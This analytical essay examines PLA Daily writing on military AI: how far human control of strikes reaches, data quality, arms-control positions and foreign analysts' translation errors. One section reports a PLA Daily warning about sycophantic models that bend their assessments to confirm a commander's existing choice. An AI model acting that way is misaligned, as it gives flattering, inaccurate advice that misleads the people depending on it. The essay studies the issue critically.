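Hao Fei and colleagues came closest to requiring human approval of each strike. In 2021, they wanted people to decide whether, when and how to strike. Sheng Fei and colleagues allowed looser control in 2026, with commanders setting rules in advance and small decision centres acting within them.

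Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng divide the work differently, with people making qualitative judgements and machines doing the calculation. They also describe soldiers, drones and command posts as "nodes" that observe, assess threats and share their conclusions without waiting for orders. If the enemy hits a command post, the remaining nodes keep the basic cycle going. The nodes they describe interpret the battle independently but don't fire independently, although a drone's decision about what counts as a threat is a large part of choosing a target.

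"Human control" in PLA Daily most often seems to mean general responsibility, sometimes with supervision. Requiring a person to approve each strike is a narrower standard, and many of the writers' own plans would make it difficult to meet. One person cannot carefully approve hundreds of attacks by a fast swarm, and cannot supervise machines at all once the enemy has cut communications. Writers who want speed and survivability tend to have people decide earlier, when they make the plan or set the rules, instead of at each strike.

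### When the commander has bad information

A commander's final decision is a weak safeguard if the information behind it is wrong. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* describes a PLA Daily article of 9 June 2026 about models that tell users what they want to hear. The article blamed this on training methods and human feedback. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

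According to the article, such a model could distort its assessment to support a choice the commander has already made and ignore the alternatives, which would make miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely. Keeping a human in the loop does not solve this problem, because the commander's own bias is part of the cause and the model repeats it as apparently independent advice.

People could distort military analysis long before AI. On the same page as Xu and Yang's essay, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang recommended more human intervention in computerized wargames because programs handle unexpected situations badly. They included Midway among history's most successful wargames, but it works better as a warning about human intervention. In Japan's game before the battle, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome overruled an umpire who had found that an air attack sank two Japanese carriers, and Japan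 then lost four in the real battle.

Commanders may also have trouble seeing where the information is weak. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, a PLA Daily essay of 5 November 2026 on uncertainty in command, argues that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than eliminating it.

PLA Daily also reports on actual failures, usually after they have been fixed. Xu Xiaolong (2026) visited a team of engineers in an unnamed unit who had avoided ready-made language models for fear of back doors. They first trained their own model on public data. It ran simulations quickly but got the area covered by fire badly wrong, and it misinterpreted military terms such as "coordination" and "suppression". The team then switched to data from field surveys and training records, with exact coordinates and times. Xu reports that accuracy improved but gives no error rates.

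This solution depends on honest training records. Lim points out that disciplinary regulations the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Coordinates and times are probably harder to fake than a readiness score, so the fire model may be fine. Lim worries more about decision tools that use readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records than about systems that learn mostly from sensors.

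Lim connects this danger to Xi's purges. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Only two of the commission's seven seats were still filled. Lim argues that officers who watch their superiors disappear have a reason to report only good news, and that AI will then learn from false reports.

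PLA Daily covers data quality for AI and false reporting separately, and Lim found no article that linked the purges to corrupted data for military AI. About 340 articles linked AI to training data or data quality. The yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were another 71 in the first half of 2026. The term "data fabrication" appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year.

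This silence may mean that writers see the connection but cannot publish it, or that the PLA has not recognized it. Lim thinks open sources cannot show which is true. The first explanation seems more plausible, because a writer who described the connection would have to blame Xi's campaign in the newspaper of a commission that Xi chairs.

Lim goes too far in arguing that even the first reading is serious because an army cannot fix a problem it cannot discuss in its own press. The CMC has already addressed false reporting through regulations, and officers may discuss in classified documents how it affects AI. A keyword search could also miss indirect criticism, which is the kind a careful writer would make. The June article about machines that flatter commanders could be an example, though there is no evidence that its author had human subordinates in mind.

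### International rules

If the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, the obvious solution is an international agreement. Xu and Yang do not propose one, and Rong and Hu call for stronger oversight but not for a treaty. The October 2026 essay *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms") opens with a point about effectiveness, that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability, although its title could suggest restraint.

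*规则战* ("Rule warfare"), a Military Forum essay of 16 July by Jun Tan (2026), describes at length how states make, reinterpret, evade or replace international rules to restrict a rival and reduce their own costs. The essay includes arms control among the fields where this happens, but it is not specifically about AI. Jun Tan may be a pseudonym, since the name sounds the same as 军坛, a short form of "military forum".

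Jun Tan says that "certain" states wage rule warfare and accuses hegemonic powers of presenting technology blockades as ordinary compliance. The essay also explains how weaker states can respond with new rules, standards and coalitions. An officer who accepted this view would judge a proposed limit on autonomous weapons partly by which country it would restrict most.

Official statements outside the theory pages are more favourable to international rules. The Star notes that Beijing has submitted papers to the United Nations on regulating military AI and has stressed human control. In November 2024 Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover conventional strikes, the subject of most PLA Daily essays on AI.

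On 11 March 2026, in response to a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticized giving algorithms power over life and death and letting AI "excessively" influence decisions about war. The word "excessively" leaves a lot of room for the PLA's own plans.

China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons was more specific. It proposed banning weapons that are lethal, need no human intervention during the whole task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond human expectations. Many readers take this to mean that a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned. If they are right, the ban would not cover a swarm that chose its own targets, as long as someone could switch it off.

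## How analysts abroad translate and interpret the articles

Most foreign officials and journalists encounter PLA Daily's AI essays in English, often as a sentence or two in someone else's report. To write a sentence such as "the PLA wants AI to command at the tactical level", an analyst chose some articles, translated them, judged how much their authors mattered, combined them with others and drew a conclusion about the PLA. The analyst can make a mistake at any step, and the English reader rarely sees enough to notice.

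### Who does the reading

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, did much to start the English-language discussion. Kania took the title from Chinese strategists who foresaw a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to follow. In a 2021 journal article, Kania argued that the PLA was working on AI because it feared falling behind the United States and hoped to overtake it.

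Several institutions now do similar work. The Jamestown Foundation's newsletter, *China Brief*, publishes short analyses, often of a handful of recent articles. CNA, a non-profit research organization in Virginia, published a survey, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, in 2021 and later covered Chinese AI and autonomy in a newsletter. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force think tank, translates whole texts. At RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed recent journals and news in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* in 2020, and its analyst Bresnick returned to the subject in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024).

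| Study | Material | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Iida | Largely PLA Daily, mostly 2018 to early 2020 | Authors agree that AI will transform war but not on how far it should command |
| CNA | 52 articles, 69% from PLA Daily | The concept is still in debate, but the PLA will adopt AI and autonomy anyway |
| CSET | 58 journal articles, 2016–2020 | AI will improve targeting but weaken strategic stability |
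| Bresnick | 59 journal articles, 2020–2022 | The PLA has trouble with data, sensors, communications and testing |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and news articles, January 2024 to July 2025 | Research concentrates on faster kill chains |

CSET's two studies are probably the best-known work on what Chinese military experts think of AI, but both are based on journal articles, so they are not evidence about PLA Daily. CSET also publishes translations of Chinese documents from various sources, and a reader has to check whether a given one came from the newspaper.

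The difference in material explains part of the difference in tone. Newspaper essayists mostly describe how war ought to change. Of the 59 papers Bresnick reviewed, 20 came from people affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the defence industry. They were writing for other specialists, who would want to know what doesn't work yet.

### Choosing the articles

Chinese writers have published thousands of pieces on military AI, so every study covers only a sample. About 36 of the articles CNA studied came from PLA Daily, while Takagi later found 132 relevant ones in a single year.

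Searching by topic also affects which views an analyst finds. A search for articles on intelligentized warfare will find writers who think it matters, while an officer who thinks it doesn't will probably write about something else, such as camouflage. Iida found nobody who expected AI to have only a minor effect on war. That may reflect a consensus across the PLA, or only among people who choose to write about AI.

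Claims about what Chinese authors leave out depend even more on which sources are sampled. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI escaping human control, and suggest that these may be blind spots. Their other possible explanations are lack of interest, secrecy, and a belief that civilians should handle such problems. A simpler explanation is that most of their 16 journals are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and an engineer writing there about radar would have no reason to discuss how wars escalate.

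Other evidence suggests the same. Both CSET studies found that Chinese experts were worried about escalation. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng's essay on AGI, which covers loss of control and pre-emptive attack, appeared in PLA Daily in January 2025, in the middle of the period that Wang and colleagues studied.

Checking old findings has recently become harder. According to Tang's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* (2026), PLA Daily changed its website in May 2026 so that general readers can open only pages from that year. Older articles still appear in search results, but without their text. Tang analyzed two essays and had read one of them, published in February 2025, before the change. An analyst starting now would have to find a copy of that essay on another site or trust Tang's summary.

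### Translating them

The basic terms have no standard English translations. China's official translators used "smart" in the 2015 defence white paper where many analysts would write "intelligentized". In the English version of Xi's 2017 congress report, they translated informatization as "IT application". A search of English texts for "informatization" would therefore miss one of the most important statements on the subject.

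Even specialist studies contain terminology errors. The introduction to the English version of Iida's study gives the Chinese term for "intelligentized warfare" as the equivalent of "informatized warfare." The rest of the paper makes the meaning clear, but much of the study is about the difference between these two terms.

A worse case is China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (2019), an early English account of "intelligent operations" (智能化作战). It quotes six phrases that Xinhua used to explain the idea. It translates 泛在云联, roughly "cloud connection everywhere", as "full use of AppCloud", which sounds like a software product. Another phrase, 制智为要, means that control of intelligence is essential, which is the idea behind intelligence superiority (制智权). The article translates it as "system intelligence is central", which loses the notion of winning control from an enemy. China Brief printed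 the Chinese in a note, so readers can catch the mistakes.

Translation can also make different terms look the same. China Brief uses "algorithm game" for 算法博弈, a contest between the two sides' algorithms. Iida uses "game of algorithms" for 算法致胜, which is closer to "victory through algorithms". An English reader could easily conclude that two Chinese authors were using the same established concept.

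Analysts can also confuse a word's military and technical senses. China Brief's *AI Strategies in the PLA's Coastal and Air Defense* (2023) reports that Chinese experts want more "adversarial data", which it defines as inputs designed to trick an AI system. But it then describes getting these data from realistic training, including simulations of a whole interception. The Chinese word 对抗 can also refer to exercises against an opposing force, and the experts probably meant data from those. The article's definition makes their request for better exercises look like a point about computer security.

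Mistakes also spread through translation. In August 2019 a journal of Taiwan's defence ministry translated China Brief's article on intelligent operations back into Chinese. Where the English quotes the theorist Li Minghai on "intelligent warfare", the Taiwanese version keeps the quotation marks but changes the term to "intelligent operations". A Taiwanese officer who copied that line would be quoting a translation from English rather than Li's original Chinese.

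### Deciding who is speaking

China Brief introduces Li Minghai as an analyst "from the PLA Daily". Iida cites the same January 2019 essay but places Li at the National Defense University. Readers might take a staff analyst's theory as the newspaper's view, but would more readily see a professor's theory as personal. The Taiwanese translators improved the attribution without comment, writing that Li had explained the idea *in* PLA Daily.

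Printed bylines rarely help identify authors, so tracing them is one of the more useful things foreign analysts do. Wang and colleagues connected recent PLA Daily articles on AI and kill chains to people in an Eastern Theater Command air defence brigade, the Academy of Military Sciences and the military district of Henan province, among others, so not all the writers were professional theorists. Searching for names from such studies is more reliable in Chinese characters, because the romanized spellings can be wrong. The same paper spells the name of a major general, 吕运成, as "Lu Yuanchen" instead of the standard Lü Yuncheng, and a search for the misspelling would miss the general's other work.

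News reports often treat articles in the paper as the view of the whole military. When an article on ChatGPT appeared in PLA Daily, Zhang Tong of the South China Morning Post reported it as the first time that China's armed forces had publicly discussed the technology. In April 2026, Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* described a commentary in the paper as the military's "mouthpiece" urging the PLA to adopt AI faster. Readers can't tell from that label whether an article is an editorial or an officer's signed essay.

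### From articles to the PLA

Combining many articles should protect against giving too much weight to one author, but it can flatten what the authors argued. Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, whose 2019 PLA Daily article Iida summarizes, divided command into three levels:

- At the tactical level, AI should have authority in fast fighting such as missile defence, unless the situation is politically sensitive or unusually complex.
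- At the campaign level, people could hand over part of the work, such as planning and choosing targets.
- At the strategic level, people should keep the final decision however good AI becomes.

One analyst could cite this article as evidence that the PLA wants machines in command, and another could cite it as evidence that the PLA insists on human control. An analyst filling in a table with a single column for "supports human control" would have to choose between these readings.

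Iida also notes that Chinese authors had at least three terms for decisions that people and AI make together, and takes this as a sign that they had not agreed on how the arrangement should work. This is plausible, but "joint decision making" and "joint decisions" may just be two ways of writing the same thing.

A rise in the number of articles is also hard to interpret. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reported an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI that spring. The United States was then using AI in a war with Iran, so military writers would have had plenty to write about whether or not PLA policy had changed.

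The most common mistake in the last step is to present a capability the PLA might develop as one it already has. The 2023 China Brief article credits the PLA with "sophisticated algorithmic technology" that is good at coordinating satellites, but the note for this claim cites a 2020 journal article about how AI could apply to aerospace defence. Another mistake is to treat the Chinese writers as decisionmakers. Wang and colleagues write that "many PLA decisionmakers" are starting to recognize the difficulties of AI, but most of their evidence on this point comes from researchers and newspaper writers.

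Analysts also infer the PLA's weaknesses from the recommendations in the articles. Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the PLA lacks it, because open criticism could damage an author's career. Tang takes two Military Forum essays on "battlefield execution", the ability of front-line commanders to carry out a superior's intent, as a sign that the PLA still sees gaps in its joint operations. The method is sensible, but because nearly every theory essay ends in recommendations, it can suggest where a problem lies but not how serious it is.

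Tang makes a stronger claim about command, writing that tighter political control after the purges of 2025 and 2026 has not "in practice" reduced front-line commanders' freedom. But Tang's evidence is the conduct prescribed in the two essays, and officers may actually be much more cautious.

### One article on air warfare

In September 2025 PLA Daily published an essay by Chai Shan titled "How Will the Form of Air Warfare Change in the Future?" Chai expected air combat to become intelligentized, with uncrewed aircraft in the lead and AI helping manage the battle. Stealth aircraft would spread out over a wide area and fire long-range missiles from beyond visual range, while deepfakes and computer viruses confused the enemy's systems. CASI translated the essay and said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy" but was not necessarily doctrine.

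The Washington Times (2026) reported on the translation the following February. It called the essay an "internal" military report, even though the story named the newspaper that published the essay. It quoted CASI on orthodoxy but left out the qualification about doctrine. It also presented a general forecast about air forces as an account of what the PLA was building.

Chai was probably describing American developments, at least in part, as PLA theorists often do, and the story's vocabulary should have been a warning of this. The new kinds of warfare it lists include "mosaic warfare", "decision-centric warfare" and "algorithmic warfare", all familiar American terms. The first came from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Pentagon used the last in the name of the team that ran its AI programme Project Maven. The story also describes the PLA as developing "advanced battle management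 systems", nearly the name of a US Air Force programme.

Analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, say that such writings are not authoritative. This judgement is compatible with CASI's. An essay is orthodox if the paper's editors see nothing in it that conflicts with the party's line. It is authoritative only if it binds someone or reports a decision, and Chai's essay does neither. CSBA's warning is more useful to anyone trying to work out what the PLA's air force will buy or how it will fight.

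Iida cites a July 2019 PLA Daily essay on drone swarms that also carries Chai's name, so Chai is apparently a regular contributor with a long interest in uncrewed aircraft. That makes the 2025 essay a little less likely to be a sudden signal from the leadership.

### Is it just talk?

Some critics call Chinese public statements about AI "cheap talk", because writing about a weapon takes little effort and a state can gain from exaggerating its strength. CSET designed its 2020 study to address this objection. The study used articles by officers, engineers and academics who work on the technology, rather than leaders' speeches and official plans. Bresnick adds that these authors write for other Chinese experts, whom they have little reason to mislead.

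PLA Daily's contributors know that foreigners read it, so some articles may be meant to mislead them. Still, the paper can't easily mislead Washington without also misleading its own troops, who need to know whether to trust their equipment. Admissions that the PLA lacks data or that its officers don't understand AI are especially hard to explain as boasting. The simplest explanation is that the writers believe what they say. They could be exaggerating to win funding, but they would still be addressing a domestic audience.

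The objection that PLA Daily is propaganda applies better to its news pages. Wang and colleagues think that news and opinion pieces stay closer to the party's positions than academic work does, and may leave out embarrassing problems. If so, a reader who sees a successful trial reported in PLA Daily learns little about how many trials failed.

A second dispute is over whether the articles amount to doctrine. China Brief concluded in 2019 that Chinese theorists were creating an "underlying strategic doctrine" for AI. Five years later, Bresnick found that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. CNA more cautiously treats the articles as a debate and expects the PLA to adopt AI while the debate continues. Even if no single theory is official, that forecast can hold because the articles broadly agree that AI is worth having.

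Some of the ideas foreign analysts find in these articles may be American in origin, as Chai's vocabulary and the heavy use of the OODA cycle suggest. An essay that borrows can still be useful, because PLA authors choose which American ideas to study, sometimes in order to defeat them. A good translator would mark each borrowed term and make clear whether the author is recommending the idea or describing an enemy's plan.

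CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this to the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. American analysts risk overestimating Chinese forces in the same way if they read a PLA essay as a description of those forces. Each side could then cite the other's articles as a reason to develop military AI faster.

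### General-purpose AI or AGI?

The term 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. A government that promotes general-purpose AI may only want useful software. In October 2025, Matthew Johnson of Jamestown argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy, relying heavily on the use of this term in policy documents. *PLA Daily translation: reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Johnson did not adequately address the ambiguity.

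The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had pointed out the double meaning. He was sceptical that China was racing to build AGI, but acknowledged that he had no view into its defence sector. In February 2026 Kyle Chan of RAND found that Chinese policy documents rarely mentioned AGI, and noted that the term had not been used in Xi's Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

The ambiguity weakens Johnson's evidence but does not prove the opposite, since some officials may well mean AGI when they write 通用人工智能. Translators have to judge from context. Rong and Hu's essay is easy to interpret because they put the English letters "AGI" in the title and discuss machines more intelligent than people. The essay shows that two scholars at the National Defense University take AGI seriously, which partly fills the gap that Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted, but it cannot show that AGI is central to anyone's strategy.

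### Contracts, journals and the newspaper

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 AI-related PLA contracts from 2020. According to Bresnick, CSET's research found that the PLA was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition. Contracts are better evidence of what a unit wants than essays are, because the unit has to pay for what it orders. But public contract notices omit secret programmes, and a purchase doesn't prove that the product works or that anyone uses it.

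Wang and colleagues compared journals with news coverage. Journals published far more on weapons than on logistics, while official media repeatedly featured logistics, including reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies. Official media also ran many reports about education and simulated training. For faster OODA cycles and groups of machines working together, Wang and colleagues found concepts but no publicized results. That could mean the PLA has made little progress there, or that it publicizes its work on logistics but keeps quiet about weapons.

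Analysts can combine several kinds of sources to study Chinese drone swarms. Chai's 2019 essay explains that an officer might want swarms because they cost less than missiles and can keep working after losing some drones. Recent journal articles show that researchers are working on narrower problems, such as how to divide targets among the drones in a swarm or how several drones can catch intruders one after another, though Wang and colleagues sometimes had only the abstracts. Contracts could show whether units are buying the parts. The "unmanned intelligent" units in Beijing's September 2025 parade are evidence that the PLA has some hardware and wants people to see it. None of these sources would show whether a Chinese swarm can still find its targets when an enemy jams it.
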